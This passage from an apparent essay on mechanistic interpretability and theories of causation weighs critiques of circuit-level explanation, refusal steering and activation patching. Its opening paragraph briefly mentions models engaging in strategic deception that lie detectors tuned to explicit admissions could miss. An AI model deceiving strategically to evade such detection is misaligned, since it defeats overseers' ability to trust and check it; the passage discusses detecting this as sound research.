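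Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception, so they advise testing on different kinds of data. Researchers still disagree about how much a theory of the model adds to such tests. Joshi and colleagues are right that a list of passed tasks can't be used to explain which new task a model will fail first. But theories can mislead as well. The DeepMind team expected probes built from a few interpretable features to generalise better than ordinary ones, but testing them on a task showed that they mostly didn't. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that whether transportability can be used to predict where an edit will work is still an open question.

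### Mechanisms at the wrong level

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott published a harsher criticism, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking individual molecules. They doubt that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a model whose weights fill terabytes. A summary would leave out the rare cases, where the risks often lie.

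They also cite past results. Researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. These are good reasons to distrust explanations that nobody has tested outside their original setting. The argument about length is weaker, because an explanation of why a model refuses bomb recipes doesn't have to describe everything else the model does.

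Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend instead studying representations spread over many neurons, and amplifying or suppressing them to control the model. In the refusal example, they could accept as evidence that strengthening a representation of harm makes the model refuse more across many kinds of request, without any account of the attention heads involved. That is still evidence from an intervention. They object to the level of explanation, and Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels and that no single level is the only mechanistic one. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports both sides to some extent. It was a practical success for interpretability, which Hendrycks and Hiscott had said offered roughly no returns, but the success came from steering a representation rather than tracing a circuit.

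### A Humean who accepts the experiments

None of these positions settles whether causation is anything more than regularity. Papineau presents his theory as a return to the regularity view. On his account, $X$ causes $Y$ if and only if $X$ comes before $Y$ in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose leftover influences are independent. He takes no position on what laws are, so a Humean can add that these laws belong to the best system for summarising everything that happens.

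Papineau can also explain why experiments work. When a researcher sets the value along a refusal direction regardless of the prompt, the value no longer correlates with blunt wording, so any remaining correlation between the value and refusals is due to the direction's influence. Like Woodward, he requires that the edit not disturb the model's other dependencies.

A Humean would therefore accept the same patching and steering results as Woodward, treating them as further regularities about what happens when people edit activations. She would also accept an inference from observation alone if the data were rich enough and included the common causes. But neither she nor an interventionist would predict refusals of polite requests from 95 refusals of blunt ones, because the 95 refusals fit more than one set of laws.
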